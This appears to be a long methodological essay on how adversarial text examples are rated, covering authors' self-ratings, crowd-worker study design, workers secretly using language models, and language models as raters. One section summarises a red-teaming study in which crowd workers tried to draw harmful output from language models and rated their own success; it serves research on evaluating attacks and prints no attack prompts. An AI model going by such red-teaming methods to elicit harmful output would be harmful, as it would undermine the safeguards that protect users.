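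The 33.24% figure is also hard to reconcile with *Adversarial NLI*. Kiela and colleagues count 170,294 examples for the task, and about 169,000 of them come from the three rounds by Nie and colleagues, which had a validated error rate of 9.52%. Even if all the remaining thousand or so examples had fooled the model, the combined rate would be only about 10%. The 33.24% may cover only the newest round, or Kiela and colleagues may have calculated it differently. The rate from Nie and colleagues is the better figure for a typical validated error rate on this task.

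A validated error rate also depends on who writes the questions. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) reports the rate for each of four models both over all questions and as a macro-average, which gives equal weight to groups of different sizes. Adding one set of human-written questions to the training data lowered the overall rate from 21.4% to 15.5% but the macro-average only from 20.7% to 17.6%, so about half of the apparent improvement came from the averaging method.

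### Red-teamers' ratings of their own attacks

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before someone else does. Attackers of language models usually try to get harmful output. They write a whole conversation instead of altering a text, but the rating problem is the same. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, collected 38,961 such attacks at the AI company Anthropic. The 324 crowd workers who made them rated their own success after each conversation, from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Most ratings were near one end of the scale or the other, and workers reported success in about 35% of attacks.

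For 1,000 of the attacks, three other people read the conversation and answered the same question on the same scale. Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, on which 1 is perfect:

| Who is compared | Scale | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker and three reviewers | 0 to 4 | 0.32 |
| The attacker and three reviewers | success (3 or 4) or not | 0.49 |
| The three reviewers alone | success (3 or 4) or not | 0.55 |

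Leaving out the attackers' ratings raised agreement, so attackers agreed with reviewers somewhat less than reviewers agreed with each other. The published figures give a rough estimate of the gap. Four raters form six pairs, three between reviewers and three between the attacker and a reviewer. If the reviewer pairs average 0.55 and all six average 0.49, the pairs with the attacker average about 0.43. This estimate assumes that chance agreement is the same for both kinds of pair, which may not be quite right.

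Kappa doesn't show whether the attackers rated their attacks higher than the reviewers did, lower, or just less consistently. Each group's average rating would show which, but Ganguli and colleagues discuss only the agreement. The reviewers may have agreed with each other for reasons unrelated to the attackers' bias. They came from the freelance platform Upwork, while most attackers came from Mechanical Turk. The reviewers also shared a chat channel where they could ask questions and compare examples, which would tend to lead them to a common standard.

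The experiment probably shows mainly that reviewers' disagreement with one another was larger than any effect of being the attacker. Three people with no stake in an attack had an agreement score of only 0.55 on whether it had worked. Ganguli and colleagues had deliberately left "harmful" undefined, and some attacks needed expert knowledge to judge. A reviewer who knows no chemistry can't tell whether the model's instructions for making a drug would work, and often the attacker can't either.

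Using self-ratings instead of another measure changed one of the study's main findings. According to the attackers' own ratings, larger models were not clearly harder or easier to attack. Ganguli and colleagues also scored each conversation with a program that had learned from people's choices between more and less harmful replies. According to the program's scores, models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew. Attackers may have judged success relative to what seemed achievable, so that they counted even a mild insult from a very polite model as a success. But the program's scores aren't neutral either, because the researchers had trained those models to do well on them.

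Workers on Mechanical Turk got a flat $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, so they earned nothing extra for high self-ratings but could earn more per hour by working faster. Some reused a template, asking for an insulting term for one group after another with a different first letter each time. Attackers and reviewers might agree that all of these attacks worked, so the ratings wouldn't reveal the repetition.

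### Recent projects

Later projects have mostly stopped relying on authors to rate their own examples. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) had 54 experts from nine countries look for cultural bias in four language models. According to the University of Tokyo (2024), whose team took part, the experts flagged conversations at one site while annotators at another checked them in real time. IMDA's *Executive Summary* reports 1,335 successful attacks but not how many claims the annotators rejected, so readers can't tell how accurate the experts' own judgments were.

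In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), attackers paraphrase short statements to change whether a classifier labels them deceptive. The instructions allow ten attempts and require the paraphrase to keep the original meaning. The classifier's output determines whether the attack worked, and human raters assess the texts afterwards.

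The most prominent case of authors' errors getting through is *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions written by subject experts to test AI models. The paper describes each answer as unambiguous and easy to verify. The organisers tried every question on leading models and rejected it if a model gave the author's answer (University of Sydney, 2026). This is the selection process from the thousand-sentence example above, and a question with a wrong answer from its author is among the most likely to pass.

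The research organisation FutureHouse later checked the exam's chemistry and biology questions and concluded that published research contradicts about 29% of the answers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that expert reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully. FutureHouse blames the incentive to write questions that models fail. Scale AI, one of the companies behind the exam, did its own check and put the figure at 18%. Even that is high for a test written by specialists in their own fields. But a small rate of ordinary mistakes would produce it once questions are filtered for those that models fail, so it doesn't show that the specialists were vain or dishonest.

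### Telling bias from honest disagreement

FutureHouse and Scale AI also disagreed with each other, and neither had written the questions. Some disagreement between an author and a reviewer is normal, and it is self-evaluation bias only if it arises because the author wrote the text.

*Adversarial NLI* includes an example of ordinary disagreement. The passage defines melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast to ranged weapons. The worker wrote that melee weapons are "good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat" and labeled the sentence "definitely incorrect". Two of the three checkers agreed, and one chose "neither", perhaps thinking that a person can throw an axe. A different pair of checkers could have rejected the example, even though the worker wasn't inflating anything.

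Disagreement of this kind grows when the criterion is vague. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that researchers often adopt a definition of success from an earlier dataset or program without stating it. The review also applied eight ways of judging harm to the same model outputs. The choice of judge and cut-off changed the success rate, and in one comparison it changed which model looked more robust. An author and a reviewer who use different definitions can disagree even if both are fair.

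IMDA (2025) calls red-teamers' judgments of harm subjective and says that other people must verify them. Its annotators worked from a written guide that covered borderline cases, with a threshold for harm suited to each country. Authors need the same guide before they start, because if only the reviewers have it, part of the difference between the two groups' ratings will come from the guide.

If authors and reviewers differ only in taste, authors should rate texts higher than reviewers do about as often as they rate them lower, over several hundred texts. If authors' ratings are higher far more often, the difference is systematic, but the cause may not be vanity. Authors have seen the original text, and reviewers often haven't. To rule this out, researchers can show some reviewers the original and the changes. If a gap remains, it is more likely to come from authorship. Both groups should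 also rate some texts that neither wrote, such as the output of an attack program, because authors who are generous to every text aren't biased towards their own.

Hiding the method would have addressed a different part of the pilot's problem. To do this, You and Lowd could have removed the method names from the 532 examples, shuffled them and rated them again some weeks later. They would still have recognised many of their own phrases, but each could have rated the examples the other had made. With two raters, the study would still have been small, and both would still have known the hypothesis.

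### What self-ratings are good for

Self-ratings are an easy way to decide what to check. Sheng and colleagues' workers tried 75,669 questions and claimed success on 33,074. The team reviewed only the claimed successes, which cut the checking by 56%. This works if missing a success does little harm, as when the aim is to collect good examples, but it is unsuitable for estimating how often a model fails.

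Low ratings are more trustworthy than high ones when authors have something to gain from a high rating. An author who gives their own text a 2 for grammar has probably seen a real error, and the researcher can discard the text or send it back before paying anyone to review it. If the author gives it a 5, the researcher should still have it reviewed.

Authors also know what meaning they intended, which no reviewer does. Comparing it with a reviewer's reading can show whether it came across. Nie and colleagues asked workers to explain why they thought the model had failed, and the worker who wrote "laid waste to" suggested that the model didn't recognise the phrase. Such explanations are guesses about the model, but they help a checker know what to look for and may prevent a valid example from being rejected because it looks wrong at first.

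The biases above also apply to ratings of effort and helpfulness, which only the author can give. An author who knows that the researchers built the Saliency colours may want to call them helpful. Researchers can reduce this bias by having someone other than the tool's designers run the sessions, and by asking authors which of two methods they would choose for their next text.

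## Setting up ratings by independent crowd workers

Measuring how far authors overrate their own examples requires ratings of the same examples from other people. You and Lowd planned to recruit 30 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and have each of them rate about 50 texts for grammar and plausibility. That would give 1,500 ratings, or three for each of 500 texts. They hoped to collect at least 2,000 examples, so about three-quarters would have only the author's rating.

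Rating all 2,000 examples would take 120 workers and cost $1,200 to $1,500 at the planned price of $0.20 to $0.25 per text, compared with $300 to $375 for the 500. The 500 are probably enough to compare the methods if the researchers draw them at random from each method and each author. They shouldn't pick the examples that authors rated highest, because some of those ratings are high by luck, and a second rater would give those examples lower scores on average even if authors had no bias.

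### Recruiting people who had no part in the attacks

You and Lowd would exclude any worker who took part in the attack tasks. Someone who has spent hours trying to fool a model knows what to look for and might come across their own texts. The rule would exclude few people in their study, because the writers come from a local university and work in person. Mozes and colleagues kept the two groups apart by recruiting writers on Mechanical Turk and raters on Prolific, although a person can have accounts on both. Researchers should also turn away colleagues and students who know which method the researchers expect to win.

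The raters would be adult native speakers of English. Platforms can check where workers live more easily than which language they grew up speaking. In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers judge the output of three attack programs and accepted only people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada. This keeps out many people with weak English but lets in non-native speakers who live in those countries. Researchers can also ask workers for their first language, ideally before they know which answer qualifies them.

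You and Lowd also required workers to have completed more than 1,000 tasks with an approval rate above 98%, the thresholds Mozes and colleagues had used for their writers. Approval rates are a weak filter. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study in which workers labelled Reddit posts, used nearly identical thresholds and still admitted several prolific workers who labelled posts without reading them. Agreement in the first two batches was 0.746 and 0.710, below the roughly 0.80 the researchers had expected. After they removed those workers and had others relabel the posts, agreement rose to 0.866 and 0.908.

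The researchers say that many employers don't reject bad work because they fear bad reviews from workers, so careless workers keep high approval rates. From the twelfth batch on, the team admitted only workers who had already given it at least 20 labels of adequate quality.

Some of the rise in agreement may come from the method itself, since removing raters who often disagree with the others makes the remaining raters look more consistent. This does little harm when a question has a right answer. But honest raters disagree about plausibility, so removing those in the minority would make plausibility ratings look more reliable than they are.

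### Hiding where each text came from

You and Lowd would show the texts in random order without saying who or what had written them. Workers may still be able to identify the source from the formatting. The film-review sentences in their study are in lower case with spaces around the punctuation, and an attack program keeps that formatting. A person who retypes part of a sentence may write "it's" where the original has "it 's", and a worker who notices could sort texts by source without judging their quality. Researchers can prevent this by giving all the texts the same formatting.

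Each worker should also see only one version of any original. You and Lowd planned to have three participants attack each original independently. A worker who sees "Pabst disconsolate Ribbon beer" and later "Pabst cheap beer" will probably think the second phrase is better than if they had seen it alone, and can tell which words somebody changed.

Splitting the 500 texts into ten fixed lists of 50 and giving each list to three workers ensures that every text gets three ratings. If the 30 workers each drew 50 texts at random instead, a text would still get three ratings on average, but about 21 texts would get none and about 41% would get fewer than three. Every list should have the same number of texts from each method, so that a strict worker lowers all the methods' scores equally.

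### Asking workers to guess the source

Workers in You and Lowd's plan rate each text and identify its source. The plan doesn't specify the possible answers, but they would have to be something like "a person" and "a computer program", because workers who have never seen the interface can't sensibly choose between Manual, Select and Saliency.

Texts made with Select have no correct answer under those options, because the program proposed the words and a person chose among them. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing how often workers answer "a person" for each method. If workers give that answer for 70% of Select texts and 40% of Auto texts, the human choice made the texts more convincing. Accuracy would also be a poor measure, because a worker who always answers "a person" would be right 75% of the time if the four methods supply equal numbers of texts and the three that involve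 a person count as human.

The guess can also influence the plausibility score, just as ratings of clarity may have influenced suspicion in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues. Asking for the guess last prevents this only for the first text, because the worker then expects the question. It is therefore better to have other people guess. Mozes and colleagues used separate groups of 120 raters for sentiment and naturalness.

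### Mixing in unaltered texts

You and Lowd mention only adversarial examples in the raters' lists. Adding unaltered texts would show what score ordinary writing gets from the same people. Meng and Wattenhofer (2020), in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, show how much this can matter. They tested an attack that replaces words with synonyms on film reviews and news items. For each collection, they shuffled 100 altered texts together with the 100 originals and had five Mechanical Turk workers do each task. In one task, workers compared a text with its original, and some pairs were the same text twice.

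| Average score, 1 to 5 | Film reviews | News items |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of altered text to its original | 3.40 | 3.29 |
| Similarity of the original to itself | 4.13 | 4.96 |
| Likelihood that a machine changed the altered text | 3.14 | 3.16 |
| Likelihood that a machine changed the unaltered text | 2.59 | 2.18 |

Compared with the originals, similarity fell by 0.73 for film reviews and by 1.67 for news items, although the attack did about equally well on both collections when judged by the altered texts alone. The attack replaced about 3% of the words in the reviews and about 15% in the news items, which fits the larger drop for news.

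Two identical texts should score 5. Meng and Wattenhofer think identical film reviews scored only 4.13 because their length made it hard to see that nothing had changed. The reviews averaged 258 words, compared with 43 for the news items. Some workers may also not have read the reviews carefully. In either case, 4.13 is a fairer standard than 5 for judging the altered reviews.

Altered texts are best compared with their own originals. Xu and colleagues instead used 50 randomly chosen originals and found that, in one setting, TextFooler's output seemed slightly more natural than unaltered writing. They conclude that its substitutes fitted the context very well. But that setting had only 50 altered texts, and the reviews they came from may have been better written than those used for comparison.

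In You and Lowd's study, 10 of the 50 texts on each list could be originals. That would cut the number of adversarial examples from 500 to 400 at the same cost. No worker should see both an original and an altered version of it during this part of the study, since the original would reveal the change.

### Order and instructions

Each worker should see the texts in a different random order, so that practice and fatigue affect all the methods equally. Researchers can also start every worker on the same few practice texts, ranging from nonsense to unaltered writing, and discard those ratings. People need to see the range of quality before they can use a scale consistently. Someone whose first text is "axerophthol review Korean film" may rate the later texts too generously.

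You and Lowd intended to explain the rating standards to the authors in person, with examples. The crowd workers need the same examples and wording, including the explanation that "grammar" here covers meaning too.

The study would also include attacks on abusive comments, which makes "appropriateness", one part of plausibility, confusing to rate. It is supposed to mean that the words suit the setting, but a worker may give an insult a 1 because it is offensive. The instructions should warn workers about the content and explain that an abusive comment can be perfectly plausible. Workers should also be able to skip a text without losing pay.

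The number of raters per text depends on how much raters disagree and on what the ratings are for. A total of 1,500 ratings allows three raters for each of 500 texts or, as in Meng and Wattenhofer's study, five for each of 300.

### An entry quiz and control questions

A control question is one whose answer the researchers already know. Xu and colleagues labelled 10% of their texts themselves to use as controls. Workers first had to get at least 80% right on a quiz of ten controls. After that, each page had ten questions, including one control, and workers had to keep their accuracy at 80% or higher. No worker saw the same control twice.

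The quiz stops nearly everyone who clicks at random. Each question had three possible answers, so a guesser has about a 1 in 300 chance of getting at least eight out of ten right. The quiz also turns away some good workers. Someone who normally gets 90% of such questions right would fail about 7% of the time, and someone who gets 80% right would fail about a third of the time.

The later controls work more slowly. If a worker gets full marks on the quiz and then clicks at random, a running score that includes the quiz takes about five pages on average to fall below 80%. By then the worker has given about 45 worthless answers. Such a worker could finish one of You and Lowd's lists of 50 texts before anyone noticed. Researchers can score the later controls separately and discard all the worker's answers after the quiz if that score is too low. When Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2021) used the same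 procedure again in *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification*, they stopped workers as soon as their accuracy fell below 80%.

Controls work better for judging whether a review is favourable, which usually has a clear answer, than for judging how natural it sounds, which is partly a matter of taste. If You and Lowd set the correct plausibility scores themselves, the quiz would select workers who share their taste, and the independent ratings would no longer be fully independent. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of text labelling, offers a solution. Its test questions came from items on which people had agreed strongly in an earlier round. A researcher testing plausibility could likewise use extreme cases such as "disconsolate Ribbon beer" and accept any low score.

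### Paying the raters

A worker who rates 50 texts at $0.20 to $0.25 each earns $10 to $12.50. By You and Lowd's estimate, the work takes no more than 90 minutes. At the full 90 minutes, the pay is $6.67 to $8.33 an hour, and the lower end is below the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. People who write the adversarial examples would get $120 for about four and a half hours, or about $26.67 an hour.

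Low pay is common in this research. Xu and colleagues' 2021 study paid $0.06 per judgment, which they expected to take 30 seconds, and they describe this rate as the minimum wage. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* paid $12 an hour, the rate Prolific recommended, and added money when the work took longer than planned. At $12 an hour, You and Lowd's raters would earn $0.36 per text if the work took 90 minutes, for a total of $540. That is $165 to $240 more than the planned budget, but small compared with the $6,480 for 54 authors.

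Paying by the text also rewards people who hurry. Researchers can reduce this incentive by timing a few workers first and basing the pay per text on their median time. A higher rate gives careful workers more reason to stay, but careless workers can still take the job.

### Rewarding authors whose texts get the best ratings

Doubling the pay of the three authors whose texts the crowd workers rate best would cost an extra $360, about as much as You and Lowd planned to spend on all the peer ratings.

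There may be too few ratings to pick the winners fairly. With 500 rated texts and 54 authors, each author would have about nine, including any that came from the Auto method. If the quality of an author's texts has a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and individual ratings vary by another 1 point around each text's true quality, the average of nine texts with three ratings each has a standard error of about a third of a point. Two equally good authors could then easily differ by half a point by chance. Rating more texts by the leading authors before awarding the bonus would help.

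A bonus for grammar and plausibility alone would also reward authors for changing as little as possible, since the original text would score very well on both. You and Lowd expect some submissions to be unsuccessful attacks, so only texts that fool the model and keep the correct label should count towards the bonus. An author's average should exclude texts from the Auto method, since the author only read them.

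### A completed study with separate raters

Mozes and colleagues collected independent ratings of the kind You and Lowd had planned, though with different texts and attack methods. Their 43 writers altered 170 usable film reviews, and four attack programs altered the same reviews. Raters on Prolific each scored 30 texts for £1.50. On average, 3.55 people rated each text for sentiment or naturalness, from 1 to 5. The texts included the unaltered reviews, whose average sentiment ratings correlated with the correct labels at 0.89, so the raters were evidently paying attention to what the reviews said.

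In the table, the usable share is the success rate multiplied by the share of successes that kept their sentiment. The last column shows the average drop in the naturalness rating from the original to the altered text, counting only successes that kept their sentiment.

| Attacker | Success rate | Successes that kept the sentiment | Approximate usable share | Fall in naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
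| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% | 0.50 |
| Genetic attack | 38.2% | 86% | 33% | -0.16 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% | 0.20 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% | 0.67 |
| SememePSO | 100.0% | 82% | 82% | 0.17 |

People therefore produced a usable example from about 28% of the reviews, and TextFooler from about 92%. These shares are approximate because Mozes and colleagues left out 80 texts whose average sentiment rating was exactly 3. For example, if ten of the roughly 83 human successes were among them, the human share would be about 25%. "Usable" means only that the text fooled the model and kept the review's sentiment, however unnatural it sounded.

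The human attacks that failed to fool the model kept the sentiment 90% of the time, compared with 58% for the successful ones. Many writers apparently succeeded by changing the review's meaning, although they had been told to preserve it. Others fooled the model without changing the meaning. One writer changed "it boggles the mind" to "it amazes the mind" and "the dullest movies" to "the simplest movies". The model's label flipped to positive, but raters still found the review clearly negative and almost as natural as the original (4.3 versus 4.5).

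The way the team chose texts for rating may have put people at a disadvantage. Writers submitted 15 or more versions of each review, and raters saw only the first one that fooled the model. A writer who found a crude solution early and improved it later would get no credit for the better version. The 58% therefore measures first successes, and may be lower than the same people could achieve if they chose which version was rated.

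None of the four comparisons between successful attacks by people and by programs showed a significant difference in naturalness. Only about 50 human texts were both successful and faithful to the original sentiment, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. In the comparison with TextFooler, the confidence interval runs from 0.41 standard deviations worse for people to 0.67 better.

### Why the pilot's better scores for people are hard to interpret

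In You and Lowd's pilot, the researchers rated their own texts and found that human-made examples were clearly better than automatic ones. Mozes and colleagues' independent raters found no significant advantage in naturalness, and people did much worse at keeping the sentiment. Self-evaluation bias would explain the contrast, but so would several differences between the studies:

| | You and Lowd's pilot | Mozes and colleagues |
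|---|---|---|
| Texts | Single sentences from film reviews | Whole film reviews |
| Writers | The two researchers | 43 crowd workers |
| What writers could change | Anything in Manual and Saliency, up to five words in Select | One word for another |
| Text that got a rating | The author's submission | The first version that fooled the model |
| Quality questions | Grammar, including meaning, and plausibility | Sentiment and naturalness |

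Text length alone could change the results considerably. BAE kept the sentiment in 82% of its successes here, but readers in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues gave the original label to only 55.4% of BAE's texts, which had at most 50 words. When one word in a long review changes from "bad" to "good", other sentences still show what the reviewer thinks. The two studies also chose their texts differently, so length may not explain the whole gap.

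The rule against adding or deleting words probably hurt people more than programs, because people are good at rephrasing. The rule would have excluded You and Lowd's "cheap beer", which replaced two words with one. The researchers' knowledge of language models is a less convincing explanation for the pilot's better results, because Mozes and colleagues also tried their task on academics with experience in language processing, who fooled the model even less often than the crowd workers did.

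A direct test would be to have three crowd workers rate each of the pilot's 532 examples. This would take 1,596 ratings and cost $319 to $399 at You and Lowd's prices. The texts, writers and methods would be the same for both sets of ratings, so any difference would have to come from the raters.

### Untrained raters and experts

A 2008 study by Snow and colleagues, cited in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), found that the combined judgments of non-experts can match expert quality on a range of language tasks. The correlation of 0.89 in Mozes and colleagues' study suggests that this also holds for judging the sentiment of film reviews.

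Combining ratings removes errors that differ from person to person, but it can't remove an error that most people make. If nearly all the workers overlook a wrong subjunctive, adding more workers won't help, and a linguist would do better. Workers can be better judges of plausibility, though. A linguist may object to a phrase that ordinary customers use all the time, and so misjudge whether a fake review would fool a customer.

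An expert can also be more useful for checking the crowd's ratings than for replacing them. If a linguist rates 50 of the texts for grammar and the crowd's average scores are consistently higher, the workers are probably missing errors. Researchers can then treat the crowd's grammar scores as an upper limit and still use its plausibility scores.

### Workers who answer with a language model

Since 2023, researchers have also had to worry that workers will paste the questions into a chatbot. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed answers from language models. The share was 60% among researchers with more than five years of experience, who had probably run more studies and may also be better at noticing such answers.

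The choice of platform seems to matter more than the screening rules. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey about drones and privacy on two platforms in July and August 2025. On both, they required an approval rate above 98% and paid $15 an hour. They suspected participants of using a language model if they copied a question and pasted in outside text, pasted in text at least once per written answer, or admitted using one.

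| Survey | Participants | Suspected of using a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific, 5 minutes | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific, 10 minutes | 50 | 2% |
| Prolific, with a request not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
| Mechanical Turk, 5 minutes | 49 | 83.7% |
| Mechanical Turk, with copying and pasting disabled | 51 | at least 27.5% |

The differences within Prolific could be due to chance, since 8% is only four people, but the gap between the platforms is far too large for that. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together or using several accounts. You and Lowd's plan dates from 2022, and anyone carrying it out today would have good reason to choose another platform.

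Prolific has this problem too. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot in which 45% of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste on a page with a written question. That figure isn't comparable with the 8%, because a single copy or paste was enough to count. Across Xu and Malkin's surveys, excluding the one that blocked pasting, 30.7% of participants copied or pasted at least once, and many of them were not under suspicion.

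Nearly all of this evidence concerns written answers, while raters mostly click on numbers. Xu and Malkin couldn't tell whether people also used models for multiple-choice questions, but one result suggests that many didn't. Only 67.4% of the suspected model users answered a simple comprehension question correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others, although all the chatbots Xu and Malkin tested got it right. Many suspected users may have used a model for the writing and clicked through the rest without reading. In a rating study, that would be ordinary inattention, which control questions can still catch.

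Speed is a poor way to identify these workers. Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed model-written answers, 28 had treated unusually fast completion as a sign. But the suspected model users in Xu and Malkin's study took a median of 607 seconds, compared with 372 for everyone else. The difference was not statistically significant.

Blocking copy and paste had mixed results on Mechanical Turk. Suspected use fell, although Xu and Malkin had to estimate it differently because they could no longer count pastes. But 29.4% of participants gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies. The software also recorded no keystrokes for 13.7% of participants, who may have switched off the block.

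Browser agents, AI systems that can read and click on web pages, are a greater threat to rating studies because they leave no pasted text. Xu and Malkin found none among their participants in 2025. When they tried such agents themselves, the agents often identified themselves as AI and declined to complete surveys meant for people, but other agents or later versions may behave differently. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that researchers designed attention checks for careless people, and that language models can follow complicated instructions. An agent will probably pass a check that tells the worker to choose "3".

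*Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) describes a labelling study with a task similar to rating adversarial text. The researchers put three attention checks among every 30 posts and discarded all of a worker's labels for that set if the worker failed two checks. They also told workers not to use AI, blocked known browser agents and flagged anyone who selected and copied the text of a post. They acknowledge that no set of rules can completely exclude AI use.

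Raters of adversarial text could also explain their score for one text on each page by typing which word seemed oddest and why. Researchers can examine the keystrokes and use the answer to check whether the worker read the text. High agreement between workers does not prove that people did the rating, because workers who use the same language model will tend to agree.

For stronger evidence, researchers could have a small group rate some of the same texts in person, without phones or other browser windows. You and Lowd already planned to bring the texts' authors into a supervised room. Ten people rating 50 texts each would add 500 ratings. If their averages for each method differed clearly from the online workers' averages, the researchers would know not to use the online ratings to judge the authors.

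## Using language models as raters

A researcher can openly ask a language model for ratings instead of paying crowd workers who may secretly use a chatbot. The model could rate every example in a study, rather than the quarter that You and Lowd planned to have people rate. *LBA* already uses GPT-4o to judge whether altered texts keep their label and are easy to understand, and *Q-FAKER* uses ChatGPT to compare the output of two attacks. Before relying on such ratings, a researcher has to find out how well they match people's ratings and whether the model favours certain kinds of text.

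### Writing the rubric

A rubric specifies what the rater should consider and what each score means. *SentAttack* (2026) asks a model to rate the fluency of adversarial text from 1 to 5, where a 1 means that errors make the text almost incomprehensible. It tells the model to ignore the text's meaning and whether it is an attack, so a fluent sentence that reverses a reviewer's verdict can earn a 5.

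A lenient rubric can make poor text look good. *SilentStriker* (2025), which describes an attack that damages a language model's stored parameters, has a judge score the naturalness of the damaged model's output from 0 to 100. Under the rubric, the judge should be "as generous as possible" and can give 60 to 80 to a sentence with clear grammatical errors or no meaning. Readers who saw only an average of 70 would think the text was fairly natural, so researchers should publish the rubric with the scores.

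The questions for human raters also suit a language model, which should likewise be given the original only when a question requires it. Sending each question as a separate request keeps one answer from influencing the next.

### Scores, choices and repeated runs

A researcher can ask a language model to score each text or to choose between two, but a choice can't show whether either text is good. In *Q-FAKER*, ChatGPT chose between a text from the paper's own attack and one from a rival, CT-GAT, 166 times per question. It chose *Q-FAKER*'s text 65% of the time for naturalness, 57% for meaning and 67% for grammar.

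Models also sometimes choose a text because of its position. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) runs each comparison in both orders and discards items where position affected the choice. Counting those items as ties instead would keep the close cases in the sample.

A model can give different scores to the same text if its software picks words partly at random. In *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025), GPT-4o-mini rated the fluency of 250 texts three times on a scale from 0 to 2. The scores matched 87.6% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.77. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) collected five ratings per item from four Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models and found good to excellent consistency. Repeated runs measure only how stable a model's ratings are. A model can make the same mistake on every run, such as giving "disconsolate Ribbon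 beer" a 5 for plausibility, so five runs of one model shouldn't count as five raters.

### How well models agree with people

Few studies compare human and language-model ratings of adversarial text. In an early one, *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023), two people and GPT-4 compared examples from TextFooler, BAE and a new attack that used a language model. Both the people and GPT-4 chose the new attack's examples more than half the time for grammar, meaning and being hard to detect. The comparison was probably easy, because TextFooler's output is often awkward.

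*LBA* reports how often GPT-4o and ten volunteers gave altered texts their original label:

| Attack | Film-review sentences: GPT-4o | Film-review sentences: volunteers | Whole film reviews: GPT-4o | Whole film reviews: volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLA | 60.6% | 62.8% | 61.0% | 64.4% |
| TextHoaxer | 66.1% | 66.0% | 88.8% | 88.6% |
| LeapAttack | 65.5% | 67.5% | 88.9% | 86.9% |
| HQA-Attack | 62.4% | 65.2% | 89.3% | 88.3% |
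| LBA | 66.2% | 70.4% | 91.9% | 90.6% |

The averages differ by at most about 4 points, and LBA ranks first and HLA last in both columns. However, the volunteers read texts made with a larger query budget, which usually produces better texts. Similar averages also don't show that raters agree on individual texts. Two raters who each give the original label to 66% of the texts could agree on as few as 32% of them. *Q-FAKER* can't show such agreement either, because its human raters compared altered texts with originals, while ChatGPT compared two attacks.

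Related judgments provide more evidence. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated 14 studies in which people had labelled texts, and split them by how well the people agreed. In the half with higher agreement, alpha was 0.61 between people and, for all but one of the models, 0.47 to 0.64 between people and models. In the other half, the corresponding figures were 0.28 and 0.29 to 0.44. Low agreement between people and a model on plausibility may therefore reflect disagreement among the people rather than a poor model.

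Language models have become better at judging whether sentences are acceptable. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that a recurrent network's predictions reached a correlation of 0.53 with average human ratings in 2017, and that BERT and a similar model later reached 0.70 to 0.74. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026), ratings from Qwen2.5-72B correlated at 0.82 with people's ratings of 64 general statements, such as those about what a kind of animal is like. But when the question was how common the stated features are, correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.85 across models, so a good result for one model doesn't justify using another.

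How well a language model's ratings match people's also depends on the criterion. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) had Qwen3.5-35B check the grammar and meaning of 100 generated texts, and the model's verdicts matched human labels 80.9% of the time. *Beyond Belief* (2026) tested a language model judge that scored how trustworthy false claims sound. On 180 texts, the judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.22 with people's ratings.

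### High agreement with few errors found

The most detailed recent comparison is in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026). A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, one meant to be acceptable and the other not. About 20 crowd workers had judged each of 348 English pairs. For 19 pairs, at most half the workers chose the sentence the designers considered acceptable.

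Tang and Qu tested whether language models could find those 19 pairs, either by choosing the better sentence or by rating each sentence from 1 to 5. In the rating task, the two sentences never appeared in the same request. A rater "flagged" a pair by choosing the unintended sentence or by failing to rate the intended one higher. Tang and Qu compared every rater with the majority of the remaining workers:

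| Rater | Agreed with the majority | Share of the bad pairs it flagged | Share of its flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 86.9% | 47% | 16% |
| Five people, by majority | 93.4% | 44% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, choosing | 95.3% | 9% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, rating | 90.1% | 39% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, choosing | 94.0% | 20% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, rating | 82.7% | 52% | 13% |
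| GPT-6 Luna, choosing | 93.7% | 17% | 21% |
| GPT-6 Luna, rating | 81.2% | 38% | 9% |

When asked to choose, all three models agreed with the majority more often than five people did, but they missed at least 80% of the bad pairs. A rater who approved every pair would agree with the majority about 95% of the time and find no bad pairs. When asked for ratings instead, the models found more of the bad pairs but also flagged many good ones.

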